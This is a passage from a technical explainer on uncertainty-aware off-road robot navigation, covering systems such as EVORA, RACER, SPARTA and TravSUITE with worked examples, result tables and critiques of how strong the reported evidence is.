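The additional measurements all came from the same circular paths. Suppose a robot has driven only on slopes of up to 10 degrees. A thousand more measurements on those slopes will give a more precise estimate of its traction there, but the network will still have to extrapolate to a slope of 25 degrees. The extrapolation may even get worse, because the network can learn patterns that hold only on the familiar slopes as it fits them more closely. BADGR's three extra hours of data were so useful because they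 came from the place where the robot had failed.

With cross-entropy, out-of-distribution detection was unstable even when the team replaced the measurements with the exact traction distributions of the training landscapes, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. Combining cross-entropy with the evidence-aware earth mover's error gave the best accuracy, and out-of-distribution detection then improved steadily with more data.

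The choice of error mattered less for navigation in these landscapes. The simulated robot reached its goal in every run, and better predictions only reduced the time it took.

### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold makes the robot reject more ground. Cai and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation built from Husky recordings of two forests. They trained the traction network on data from the first forest and drove the simulated robot in the second, where a separate network trained on that forest's data supplied the true traction. They chose two start-goal pairs to highlight the danger of unreliable predictions and ran each pair ten times at every threshold.

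As the threshold increased, the success rate rose by up to 30%, coming close to 100% at a threshold of 0.75, but the robot took longer to reach the goal. The team chose the routes because they were dangerous, so 30% is closer to an upper limit than to the gain expected on an ordinary route through the same forest.

A threshold of 0.75 is strict. The least familiar training patch scores 0 by definition, so at this setting the robot avoids some ground of the kind it has already driven on. One way to choose a threshold is to fix the share of training patches that fall below it. If that share is 5% and a path crosses 40 familiar patches, the chance that at least one counts as OOD is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, assuming independent scores. Neighbouring patches tend to have similar scores, so the real figure would be lower, but even a small error rate per patch can block many good paths.

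Richter and Roy's limit has the same property. If new images from familiar places have errors like those in the training set, 1% of them will exceed the limit. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Choosing the threshold from training data controls the rate of these false alarms but not the rate of missed hazards, because the training data contain no examples of the hazards the detector should catch. Measuring the rate of missed hazards requires testing the detector on dangerous ground absent from the training data, and the measured rate applies only to similar ground.

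Cai and colleagues tried two ways of making the planner avoid OOD terrain, either assigning it zero traction or adding a penalty for entering it. Success rates were similar, but the robot arrived sooner with the penalty. With zero traction, a candidate path ends where it enters an OOD patch, whether it would have clipped the corner or headed into the middle. The penalty adds up along the path, so it is smaller for a path that clips the corner, and this difference shows which way to adjust the path.

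### Taller vegetation than the robot had seen

The outdoor test used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The traction network learned from only five minutes of walking. The team then sent the robot through vegetation much taller than any it had walked through during training. They set the threshold to 0, so the robot rejected only patches less familiar than everything in the training data. The results cover six trials, or three round trips.

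Without OOD avoidance, the robot was more likely to get stuck in places where the planner could find no better next move, and people had to drive it out. With OOD avoidance, it needed no help and reached its goals sooner. Avoiding the tall vegetation saved time in this case because the planner tended to get trapped there.

Six trials are very few, and they barely tested how the robot handles hidden hazards. The team chose areas without short, rigid obstacles, and a hand-written rule already kept the robot away from anything taller than 1.4 m. A log in the grass, like the one that WayFASTER treated as passable, would have been a harder test of whether the detector prevents collisions.

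### What refusal costs

Avoiding terrain works only if the robot has another route. In a separate part of the Spot trials, Cai and colleagues ran a comparison system with a hand-set penalty for grass and bushes. When they made the penalty large, the robot struggled to find any route because grass and bushes covered most of the area. An OOD penalty could have the same effect in a meadow unlike any in the training data.

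If every route crosses unfamiliar ground, the penalty worsens the score of all of them, and the planner may still take the one that scores best. Treating OOD terrain as having zero traction is more likely to leave the robot standing still. Richter and Roy's robot could instead continue slowly under its cautious behaviour. EVORA has no equivalent, though Cai and colleagues suggest that a robot could adapt to new terrain as it drives if a person supervises it.

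The planner sometimes avoids familiar terrain because its map is incomplete. In the simulated forest, one area of mulch had a confidence score below zero because the map around it contained many unobserved cells. Another area of mulch with fewer gaps scored higher. Driving closer might have resolved the uncertainty, but a planner that penalises every low score equally does not favour routes that would let the sensors fill the gaps.

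### Mistakes in the map

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that EVORA may fail when a place looks too different from the training environment, for instance because the lighting or season has changed. The segmentation program may then misclassify the ground. If it labels a dark patch of mud as grass, the traction network receives flat grass as input, which is among the most familiar terrain in its training data. The density is therefore high, the predicted traction is good, and EVORA applies no penalty.

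The detector can miss this kind of error because its only inputs are heights and categories. An autoencoder that works on the camera image might well have flagged the change in light, but also harmless shadows. Using features that matter to the task avoids many false alarms, but the detector can't use information lost before those features are computed. Cai and colleagues conclude that uncertainty in the segmentation needs a separate method.

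### Unfamiliar and difficult as separate layers, 2025 and 2026

Recent systems weigh unfamiliarity or respond to it gradually. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes two examples. STEPP, like Richter and Roy's system, uses reconstruction error to measure how familiar the terrain is. SALON adjusts costs and speeds according to the variance of its predictions, so a robot can slow down on doubtful ground without avoiding it entirely.

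The 2026 paper's own method starts from the point that unfamiliar ground and ground that is hard to cross are related but distinct. Like EVORA, it trains a network to estimate outcomes together with the evidence behind them. It then stores the predicted terrain properties and the epistemic uncertainty in separate layers of the map and combines them only at the end. Suppose the combined cost is

cost = difficulty + w · uncertainty

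and w is 1. A familiar rocky slope with a difficulty of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1 costs 0.7. So does a smooth but unfamiliar surface with a difficulty of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With separate layers, an operator can raise w to 2 for a robot that nobody can rescue, which makes the unfamiliar surface cost 1.2 and the slope 0.8. On a supervised drive to collect data, lowering w to 0.2 makes the unfamiliar surface the cheaper one, at 0.3 against 0.62. Neither change requires retraining the predictor.

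This makes the trade-off easier to adjust but doesn't make the uncertainty estimate more accurate. The paper compares its method with EVORA and others by features, such as whether they can adapt while driving, so the comparison doesn't show which method's estimates best predict failure on the same terrain.

PIETRA, a 2025 system that *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) cites, combines evidential learning with physics so that robots can cross out-of-distribution terrain as well as avoid it. Without relevant training data, EVORA predicts the same flat distribution for a gentle slope as for a steep one, even though the steep one is harder to climb. A physical formula could distinguish the slopes without training data from either, but it would still need an estimate of grip, and a robot can't estimate grip on ice from the shape of the ground.

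## RACER: speeds the vehicle has never driven

EVORA checks whether the ground ahead resembles the ground in its training data. But a robot can also do something new on familiar ground, such as taking a bend at twice its usual speed, and its predictor has no data on the result. RACER, which Stachowicz and Levine used to teach a small car to drive fast, handles this by raising the car's speed limit only while the predicted worst-case outcomes at higher speeds remain good. In simulation, it cut rollovers on flat ground by about three quarters. Tests on the real car also suggest an improvement, but they included only six crashes in total.

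### Predicting a range of outcomes

RACER uses reinforcement learning, so the car improves by trial and error as it drives. The car's reward at each moment is how fast it is approaching the next checkpoint. Driving at 3 m/s straight towards the checkpoint gives a reward of 3, and driving at the same speed at 60 degrees to that direction gives 1.5.

The critic network estimates the total reward that will follow an action, with later rewards counting for less. The policy network takes the sensor readings and outputs a steering command and a target speed. BADGR and EVORA compare many candidate paths while the robot drives, but RACER has no such planner, because training has already pushed the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly.

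An ordinary critic estimates only the average total. RACER's critic divides the possible totals into bins and predicts a probability for each. Its training target combines the reward the car has just received with the critic's prediction for the next moment:

target = reward + γ · (predicted distribution for the next moment)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of future rewards. Suppose the reward is 0.3, γ is 0.95, and the critic predicts a 90% chance of a total future reward of 10 and a 10% chance of a rollover, worth 0. The target is then a 90% chance of 9.8 and a 10% chance of 0.3. Repeated updates carry the low outcome back, one step at a time, to the decisions that led to the rollover.

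The average of this target is 8.85. If a slower action gives a guaranteed total of 8.5, a policy that maximises the average will choose the faster one. RACER's policy instead maximises the CVaR, which here is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes. This is 5.05 for the faster action and 8.5 for the slower one, so the policy slows down.

The critic is an ensemble, and the software pools the members' distributions before it computes the CVaR. In the earlier example of five members, where only one predicted any chance of a rollover, the pooled CVaR was 0. Averaging the members' separate CVaRs would instead give a score of 8, and that member's prediction would have little effect. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling first never gives a higher score than averaging. They also construct a case in which the members disagree about the bad outcomes and pooling doesn't lower the score, but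 in tests with random distributions, more disagreement almost always meant a lower score.

### A speed limit that rises with the evidence

At the start of training, the car may use only low speeds. The software applies the limit by squeezing the policy's requested speed, a, into the permitted range:

speed = m + h · tanh((a − m) / h)

where m is the middle of the range and h is half its width. If the range is 0 to 2 m/s, a request for 1.2 m/s passes almost unchanged, while a request for 4 m/s becomes just under 2. If the limit later rises to 4 m/s, the first request still gives about 1.2 m/s but the second now gives 3.5. The car can therefore keep what it has learned about driving slowly while it tries something faster.

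The software moves the limit in whichever direction raises the CVaR. Where the ensemble members disagree about faster driving, the worst predicted outcomes are bad and the limit stays the same. As the car drives close to the limit, it collects data that makes the members' predictions converge. If they converge on good outcomes, the limit rises a little further. The Berkeley group's 2017 robots also started slowly so that early crashes would do little damage, but they chose from a fixed set of speeds.

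Ensemble members sometimes make similar predictions for situations none of them was trained on, so RACER adds another safeguard. During training, it computes the actions the policy would have chosen without the limit and pushes the critic to spread its predictions widely for them. For actions in the recorded data, it pushes the critic toward a narrower spread. Some of the caution beyond the limit is therefore trained in directly and doesn't depend on disagreement between ensemble members.

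This works because untried actions are easy to list. If the car has never exceeded 2 m/s, the software can generate a 3 m/s command and train the critic to give it an uncertain estimate. The software has no comparable way to generate every surface or obstacle the car has never encountered.

The method also needs some actions that are safe from the start. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that not every task has them. Driving slowly is safe on open ground but not always at a ditch.

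### Rollovers in simulation

Stachowicz and Levine simulated an all-wheel-drive vehicle with suspension on an endless flat plane and on endless bumpy ground. It drove towards a random goal, then received another. A rollover counted as a failure and ended the attempt. They trained each method for 250,000 steps and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table gives the average number of failures during training and the average speed of the finished policy in m/s.

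| Method | Failures, flat | Speed, flat | Failures, bumpy | Speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method (SAC) | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a penalty for failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| Learned safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| CVaR with a bell-shaped distribution | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
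| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

The flat plane isolates the problem of unfamiliar actions because it has no bumps or obstacles, so the vehicle could roll over only by steering too hard for its speed. A detector of unfamiliar terrain would not have flagged anything.

RACER had 69 failures, 76% fewer than the standard method's 287. The version without epistemic uncertainty, which still used CVaR and the rising limit, had 122 failures and so achieved about three quarters of that reduction. Adding epistemic uncertainty cut the remaining failures by 43%. The standard deviations across the five seeds were 17 without it and 4 with it, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

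The safer car also ended up faster than the standard one. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that in ordinary training, rare, extreme failures distort the critic's estimates, so having fewer failures makes its estimates for normal driving more accurate. However, RACER was slightly faster on both kinds of ground without its speed limit, though the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

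Performance also depends on how much of the bad tail of outcomes is used in training. Training on the worst tenth produced a faster policy with far fewer failures than training on the plain average. Performance fell sharply when training used only the worst twentieth or less.

One competing method, an MPPI planner with a learned model of the vehicle, had an estimated 1,000 failures on flat ground and 2,570 on bumpy ground. Stachowicz and Levine extrapolated these figures from runs of 25,000 steps, so they are much less certain than the other figures.

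### How fair was the safety-critic test?

A safety critic predicts the chance of failure separately from the reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with the rule

risk now = 1 if the robot has failed, otherwise γ · (predicted risk at the next moment)

With γ at 0.9, an action three steps before a certain fall receives a risk of about 0.73. The policy proposes several actions, the software discards those whose predicted risk is above a chosen limit, and the robot takes one of the others. If all of them are above the limit, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

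Srinivasan and colleagues first train this critic where failures are acceptable, such as in a simulator or during slow driving, then use it to guard the robot on a harder task. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s before learning to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster speed, and a robot without the critic fell about three times as often.

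RACER's comparison left out the practice stage, so every method started from scratch and the safety critic had to learn about rollovers while it was being used to prevent them. Stachowicz and Levine note that this may have limited the critic's accuracy. The 245 failures are a fair result for a car with no earlier data, but a safety critic trained first in a simulator might have done much better.

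Practice alone would not solve the problem of new speeds. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their method keeps the risk below the chosen level, but the proof assumes that the practice data cover the situations and actions the robot meets later. A car that has practised only at 2 m/s breaks that assumption at 4 m/s, and the filter may approve a dangerous action because the critic underestimates its risk. Their walking robot coped with a much smaller increase, from 0.3 to 0.4 m/s.

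### A warning from one ensemble member

In the simulated rollover described earlier, only one ensemble member predicted the danger, and it did so too late to save the car. In another illustrated drive, the car began to tip and the critic predicted a possible rollover. The policy steered in the direction of the roll, as human off-road drivers do, and the car recovered.

Two chosen examples can't show how often a single warning is correct. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested predictions of this general kind in three simple video games. Prasad found moments when a critic predicted that one action was riskier than another, then restarted the game from each moment 2,000 times with each action. Among the 2% of moments with the largest predicted differences, the replays contradicted between 40% and 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and the type of critic.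 One of the three types of critic divides totals into bins, as RACER's critic does.

A five-member ensemble cut the share of contradicted predictions from 95% to 81% in one game and from 95% to 57% in another, but only from 100% to 98% in the third. The test could recognise real risks, since it confirmed 97% of the predictions in a simple game where Prasad had built in gambles of known size.

These results don't carry over directly to RACER. Prasad counted a predicted risk as false if the game didn't contain it, whereas RACER deliberately treats missing data as a risk and so accepts some false alarms. Stachowicz and Levine also measured actual rollovers, which fell sharply whether or not each prediction was accurate. But Prasad's audit is a good reason not to treat a low CVaR at any one moment as a reliable estimate of danger.

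### Six crashes on a real course

The real car, a one-tenth-scale model, learned to drive an outdoor figure of eight about 17 m long. Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with a standard reinforcement learning method.

| | Standard method | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Final speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

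The final speed was 14% higher. Stachowicz and Levine write in their introduction that RACER cut failures by more than half, but these counts, four crashes with the standard method and two with RACER, show a cut of exactly half. If both methods were equally likely to crash, RACER would have two or fewer of the six crashes about one time in three, and the standard method would have both of the fast crashes one time in four. The simulation is much stronger evidence that RACER reduces failures.

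The course also tested a narrow skill. The car had no camera or lidar, and its policy received only the car's speed, IMU readings and the directions of the next two checkpoints, calculated from GPS. RACER's uncertainty estimate covers new actions, but it can cover new obstacles only if the inputs contain information about them. If someone had put a log on the track, the readings before impact would have been the same as on an ordinary lap. The ensemble members would all have predicted a low risk of collision, and the speed limit would not have changed.

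Adding obstacles would probably produce many more events to count. *FastRLAP* (2023), an earlier system from the same group, recorded 82, 135 and 126 collisions while learning three real courses. The courses differ from RACER's, so these figures don't show which system is safer.

Later projects combine similar methods with other safeguards. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) also trains a policy on the CVaR of an ensemble, in this case for road traffic, and uses a filter to correct any action that violates safety constraints. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) uses predicted uncertainty in an MPPI planner to trade speed against risk on miles-long off-road drives.

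### Why a cost recorded at one speed misleads at another

RACER's critic takes the speed command as an input. Most cost maps don't, although each of their labels comes from a drive at a particular speed. Stavens and Thrun (2012), in *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, ran into this problem in data from Stanley, the car that won a 132-mile driverless race through the desert in 2005. They wanted to use the jolts recorded by the car's IMU as labels for predicting roughness from laser measurements.

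The same bump gives a harder jolt at a higher speed. Stanley's software also slowed the car once the ground became rough, so some of the worst ground produced only moderate jolts. Stavens and Thrun report that learning breaks down unless the labels account for speed. They found that the jolt grew almost in proportion to speed over the range they needed, so they divided one by the other:

roughness = vertical acceleration / speed

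Suppose the car crosses one patch at 30 mph with a jolt of 0.3 g and another at 10 mph with a jolt of 0.2 g. The raw readings make the second patch look smoother. Dividing by speed gives 0.01 and 0.02 g per mph, so the second patch is twice as rough, and crossing it at 30 mph would cause a jolt of 0.6 g. A planner that used the raw readings would prefer the second patch and might take it at full speed.

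Stavens and Thrun trained their predictor on ten miles of the race and tested it on the next ten. Slowing down before rough ground, instead of after the first jolt, reduced the shock to the car by up to half for the same finishing time.

Dividing by speed works for bumps, which are always worse at higher speed, but not for ditches, which a vehicle may need speed to jump. Zhao and colleagues store a speed-dependent cost curve in each map cell, which can represent both cases. They tested it in a simulator with three obstacles and set the vehicle's speed to slow, medium or fast by changing how far ahead the planner looked. The table gives the length of the detour in metres.

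| Obstacle | Map | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ditch | One cost per place | 2.43 | 2.72 | 2.54 |
| Short ditch | Cost depends on speed | 2.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Long ditch | One cost per place | 2.74 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Long ditch | Cost depends on speed | 0.01 | 3.62 | 0.12 |
| Bump | One cost per place | 2.52 | 2.04 | 2.94 |
| Bump | Cost depends on speed | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

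With a map that rated each place the same at every speed, the vehicle went around every obstacle. With the speed-dependent map, it drove through the long ditch at low speed, went around it at medium speed and jumped it at high speed. It slowed down for the bump and drove over it. The comparison measured detours, time and energy but did not count rollovers or stuck vehicles, so it's unclear how often the more direct routes led to either.

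A real one-fifth-scale car also jumped a snow-filled ditch and took 2.0 seconds, compared with 5.0 seconds for the detour it made when it used a conventional map. When the team changed the planner's settings to make the car drive slowly, it avoided the ditch.

Zhao and colleagues first trained the network in a simulator, then collected real training data only between 0.5 and 6.5 m/s to protect the car. With the example values given earlier for a ditch, where the cost peaks at 2 m/s, the curve gives a cost of about 0.0003 at 6 m/s, even if no run covered that speed. That may be right for the risk of getting stuck, but a car that leaves the ground at 6 m/s can also land badly, and a curve with one peak cannot represent both dangers. RACER would treat an untried speed as uncertain, whereas this map returns a low cost without indicating that it is a guess. Zhao and colleagues call the curve a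 simplified assumption and plan to replace it with a more flexible one.

### The side from which a robot approaches

A rock may slope gently on one side and have a sharp edge on the other. Dong, Papalia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds*, built a predictor called SPARTA that estimates the risk of such an obstacle for every angle of approach. Its network takes the lidar points from one patch of ground and predicts the probability of eight levels of damage. The score for each level is a smooth function of the angle φ:

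score = S(a₀/2 + a₁ cos φ + b₁ sin φ + a₂ cos 2φ + b₂ sin 2φ + a₃ cos 3φ + b₃ sin 3φ)

The function S keeps each score between 0 and 1, and dividing the eight scores by their sum turns them into probabilities. The network outputs seven coefficients for each level, or 56 numbers per patch. From these, the planner can compute the risk at any angle without running the network again. Because sines and cosines repeat every full turn, the prediction at 359 degrees joins smoothly to the one at 0. An ordinary network that takes the angle as an input has to learn this continuity from examples.

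The training labels came from a simulator that measured how much a tyre deformed as it rolled over random obstacles. Dong and colleagues use this deformation, which a real robot cannot easily measure, as a stand-in for the risk of damage. They collected 24,000 samples and added rotated copies, for a total of 216,000.

In the main test, a simulated vehicle had to cross a field 40 m wide with 1,500 obstacles, starting from 100 different points. An MPPI planner multiplied the CVaR of the predicted damage by the vehicle's speed, so it penalized a risky rock more at high speed. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal undamaged.

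| Predictor | Speed limit | Success | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA | 4 m/s | 91% | 2.6 m/s |
| Network with the angle as an input | 4 m/s | 85% | 2.5 m/s |
| Network without the angle | 4 m/s | 73% | 3.2 m/s |
| Network without the angle | 2 m/s | 79% | 1.9 m/s |
| Height of obstacles | 4 m/s | 73% | 3.2 m/s |
| Height of obstacles | 2 m/s | 75% | 2.1 m/s |

The two predictors that used the angle did best. The vehicle drove faster with the other two, which might have explained their failures, so Dong and colleagues halved the speed limit for those two. Their success rates rose by only two to six percentage points, even though the vehicle was now slower than with SPARTA. SPARTA's lead over the network with the angle as an input is less certain, because a difference of six runs in 100 could be chance.

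In another simulation, the vehicle drove through a passage filled with two kinds of rock of the same height, one of which was dangerous from the direction of travel. SPARTA's predictions made the planner slow down before the dangerous rocks, and the peak force on the tyres was 1,426 newtons. The network without the angle gave all the rocks similar risks, because each was safe from some direction, and the peak force was 2,937 newtons. With height alone, it was 4,367 newtons.

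In a small hardware test, a wheeled robot chose between two paths that had the same foam obstacle turned in opposite directions. The obstacle with its sharp side towards the robot existed only in the robot's map, so a wrong choice did no damage. SPARTA chose the safe path in all five trials, while the height rule chose the risky one in three. The robot had a complete map in advance, so the test didn't show whether SPARTA can judge a rock from the partial view it gets as the robot approaches.

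Whether a vehicle can cross a slope also depends on its direction of travel. *DGT-Map* (Singh, Noori and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to produce a separate cost map for each of eight headings. Its labels compare how far a simulated vehicle moved with how far it should have moved at 5 m/s. In one test, the vehicle could drive down a steep section of a hill but couldn't climb it. It reached its goal in 16 of 20 runs with the eight maps and in 10 with a single averaged map. With a hand-written slope formula, it also reached the goal in 16, so the benefit on this hill came from keeping the direction rather than from learning. On a sharp ridge that could trap a long van, the learned maps succeeded in 47 of 50 runs and the slope formula in 26.

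All of these labels came from vehicles trying to hold 5 m/s. A vehicle that reached the foot of the hill at 10 m/s might have enough momentum to climb it, and one that crossed the ridge faster might hit it harder. SPARTA learns the effect of the angle but uses a hand-written rule for speed, while Zhao and colleagues' curves cover speed but not direction. *VCTP* (2026) instead calculates costs from the vehicle's dimensions, heading and wheel contacts, which avoids driving every combination but requires someone to supply the vehicle's properties.

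Learning both effects from experience would take a lot of driving. With eight headings and six speeds, a robot can cross each patch of ground in 48 ways, and each crossing provides a label for only one of them. If it always crosses a patch in the same direction and at the same speed, it will not record a danger that appears only in the opposite direction.

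## TravSUITE: learning only from safe driving

Rolling over while learning is acceptable for a small car but not for a full-size all-terrain vehicle (ATV), so a person drives the ATV, and its recordings consist almost entirely of ground it crossed safely. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Field AI that learned where and how fast to drive from about four hours of such recordings. The system compares the path its planner would have taken with the path the driver took, and raises the predicted penalty for places that only the planner chose. On a 1.4 km course in the snow, the full system needed one human intervention and the weakest alternative needed four. This test is too short to show how well the system handles dangers missing from its training data.

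### Dangerous or merely unvisited

If a driver avoids every ditch, the recording contains no labels for ditches. *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (Seo, Sim and Shim, 2023) points out that the driver also covers only a small part of the ground the vehicle could have crossed. The rest of each image contains both safe and dangerous ground, with no labels to tell them apart.

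*Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) argues that a shortage of labels for dangerous ground limits what networks trained only on safe driving can learn. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches. The vehicle drove over 50 of them, another 750 were safe, and 200 were dangerous. If training ignores the undriven patches, a network can label every patch safe with no training error. If training marks all the undriven patches as dangerous, 750 of those 950 labels are wrong.

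Seo and colleagues use positive-unlabelled learning, which needs safe examples and unlabelled ones but no dangerous ones. Their network turns each pixel into a set of numbers, and training pulls the numbers for driven ground towards a common centre. Pixels far from the centre count as hard to cross. Because the network could meet this goal by sending every pixel to the centre, trees included, it must also sort the unlabelled pixels into several groups of equal size. The score still measures resemblance to driven ground, so a safe surface that no one has driven on can look dangerous.

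Even the safe labels can be wrong. If the vehicle later drives behind a tree, projecting its path onto an earlier image labels the trunk as safe ground. Seo and colleagues filter out lidar reflections from dust, rain and snow, then use the remaining lidar data to find and remove the hidden parts of the path.

### Costs from vibration

The Carnegie Mellon group first learned to score terrain by how rough the ride was. In *How Does It Feel?*, Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022) measured the strength of an ATV's vertical shaking between 1 and 30 Hz. They compared this measure with three people's average difficulty ratings for 220 five-second drives and found a correlation of 0.66. Their network, HDIF, learned to predict the shaking from the vehicle's speed and the colour and height of a patch of ground.

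HDIF could not assign a meaningful cost to a tree or boulder, because the vehicle had never driven over one. The team therefore added a hand-written rule that marked anything above a set height as impassable. On three courses totalling 4.5 km, the safety driver intervened 16 times with the combined system and 27 times with the height rule alone.

On a straight trail, the measured shaking rose from 0.084 at 7 m/s to 0.106 at 10 m/s on the team's scale, but the predicted cost fell slightly, from 0.201 to 0.195. Guaman Castro and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a lack of training data at higher speeds.

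*SALON*, by Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024), kept the vibration labels but updated its predictions as the vehicle drove. It uses a large image network, already trained on other data, to describe the ground, so it only has to learn how rough each kind of ground is to drive over. After a few seconds on grass, it could distinguish smooth vegetation from rough. When its memory is full, it discards an example of the most common combination of terrain and speed, so a long drive on gravel doesn't erase what it learned on grass.

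Trees were still a problem, so a person clicked on one tree in a map, and SALON permanently stored its appearance with a high roughness value that no sensor had measured. To handle objects that nobody had marked, SALON blocked ground whose appearance was too different from every known type.

Over five laps of a test course, SALON needed three or four interventions, depending on how much roughness the team allowed. HDIF needed 19. Velociraptor, the group's earlier system, which learned from drivers' choices, needed four and drove faster, but it took a poor route eight times, compared with twice for SALON.

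### A driver's choices as labels

A driver's route contains information that vibration data lacks, because people steer around deep water and steep drops before any sensor registers a jolt. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this information by searching for a cost function under which the driver's route would have been the best.

Many cost maps can explain the same route. If the driver goes straight to the goal, a map with no costs explains the drive as well as one that marks every tree beside the path. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, warn that large networks can also be confidently wrong about ground that drivers rarely visit. They trained an ensemble of networks and combined the predicted costs using conditional value at risk (CVaR). On a 1.6 km course, their system needed 57% fewer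 interventions than one based on the shape of the ground.

TravSUITE uses the same basic procedure. The software takes a 50 m stretch of a recorded drive, sets its end as the goal, and runs an MPPI planner on the network's current cost map. It then adjusts the costs in this direction:

new cost = old cost − η · (driver's share − planner's share)

A path's share of a cell is the fraction of the path's positions that fall in that cell, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose each path covers ten cells equally and the two paths have six cells in common. The costs of those six don't change. The costs of the four cells that are only on the driver's path fall by 0.1η, and the costs of the four that are only on the planner's path rise by 0.1η.

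The planner's paths supply the negative examples. If the network underestimates the cost of a bush, the planner produces a path through it, and comparing that path with the driver's detour corrects the error. This works only for dangers that appear in the recordings, and cells that neither the planned path nor the driver's path enters get no direct correction.

The driver may also have had no reason to avoid the planner's route. Triest and colleagues (2023) note that a driver may pass a tree on the left when the right would have been just as good. They used short stretches of driving, each with its own goal, partly to reduce this problem.

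### Filling in ground the vehicle could not yet see

A strip 2 m wide and 50 m long covers only 1% of TravSUITE's map, which is 100 m on each side. To label more of the map, Triest and colleagues used the rest of each recording. A bush may hide the trail behind it until the vehicle drives past a few seconds later and its sensors detect the trail. For each moment in the recording, the software combines past and future observations into a more complete map, and the network learns to predict that map from the observations made up to that moment.

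Earlier systems combined observations from a fixed period. At high speed, few of those observations cover the same area, and when the vehicle stands still, they all show the same view. TravSUITE instead keeps adding observations for as long as the area around the vehicle overlaps the original map. It leaves out cells the vehicle never saw from within 10 m, because distant measurements are less reliable.

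These labels cover a lot of ground that the vehicle never touched. They describe the ground's height and appearance, but not whether the vehicle could have crossed it. Still, a network that can infer dense vegetation behind a bend has a better basis for estimating cost than one that represents the area as empty space.

### A speed limit for every cell

TravSUITE also predicts a speed limit for each cell, and its planner rejects paths that exceed it. For driven cells, the label is the driver's speed. Triest and colleagues label some undriven cells zero, as though the vehicle should never enter them, but give errors on these labels only 5% of the normal weight. An earlier system for highway driving did the opposite and pushed the cost of unvisited places towards zero, which made a planner more likely to choose paths through them.

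The network predicts a distribution of speeds and is trained with the squared earth mover's distance, which EVORA also uses. Under this loss, the best prediction for cells that look alike is a weighted mixture of their labels. Suppose the driver always crosses gravel at 6 m/s. If undriven gravel cells, which are labelled zero, are as common as driven ones, the network should assign about 5% of the probability to zero, so the average prediction is 5.7 m/s. With 20 undriven cells for every driven one, half the probability goes to zero and the average falls to 3 m/s.

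For ground that nobody drove on, every label is zero, so the ideal prediction is zero however small the weight. A pond and a safe meadow that the driver had no reason to cross therefore get identical labels, although zero is correct only for the pond.

### What the filling-in contributed

Triest and colleagues tested several versions on recordings from a separate part of the training site and from a second site. The table shows how far the planned paths were from the driver's, so lower is better.

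| Version | Training site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| TravSUITE | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Fills in only the shape of the ground | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| Uses only the latest observation | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| No filling-in | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Smaller network, no filling-in | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| Fills in the map first, then learns costs from it | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Fills in the map, then uses a hand-designed cost formula | 1.46 | 1.40 |

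Learning to fill in the map reduced the distance by 21% at the training site and 9% at the second site, with the same number of driving examples. Without this task, the large network did worse than the small one, which suggests that the driven paths alone were too little data to train it.

The benefit of a learned cost is less clear. At the second site, TravSUITE did no better than the hand-designed formula, although the team had tuned that formula's weights using drivers' choices. These tests also measure how closely a path matches the driver's rather than how safe it is, and a path one metre from the driver's could be equally good or could hit a tree.

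### One lap in the snow

In the real-world test, a full-size ATV drove a course of about 1.4 km that had snow, tall vegetation and man-made obstacles, at the same site used for training. A safety operator intervened only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The team counted collisions as a subset of these interventions.

| System | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed | Top speed |
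|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, no filling-in | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s | 6.84 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s | 7.72 m/s |
| TravSUITE without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s | 7.66 m/s |
| TravSUITE with CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s | 7.16 m/s |

Triest and colleagues report 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% higher speed. Both figures appear to compare the full system with the smaller network. Interventions fell from four to one, a 75% reduction. The 80% figure fits only if collisions are added to interventions, so that errors fall from five to one, but this counts each collision twice. The 5% figure matches the increase in top speed, while average speed rose by about 4%.

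Even the drop from four interventions to one is weak evidence. If both systems were equally likely to need help, the smaller network would have at least four of the five interventions by chance about one time in five. The system with the hand-designed formula also needed only one intervention and was 16% faster than TravSUITE, but that intervention was for a collision.

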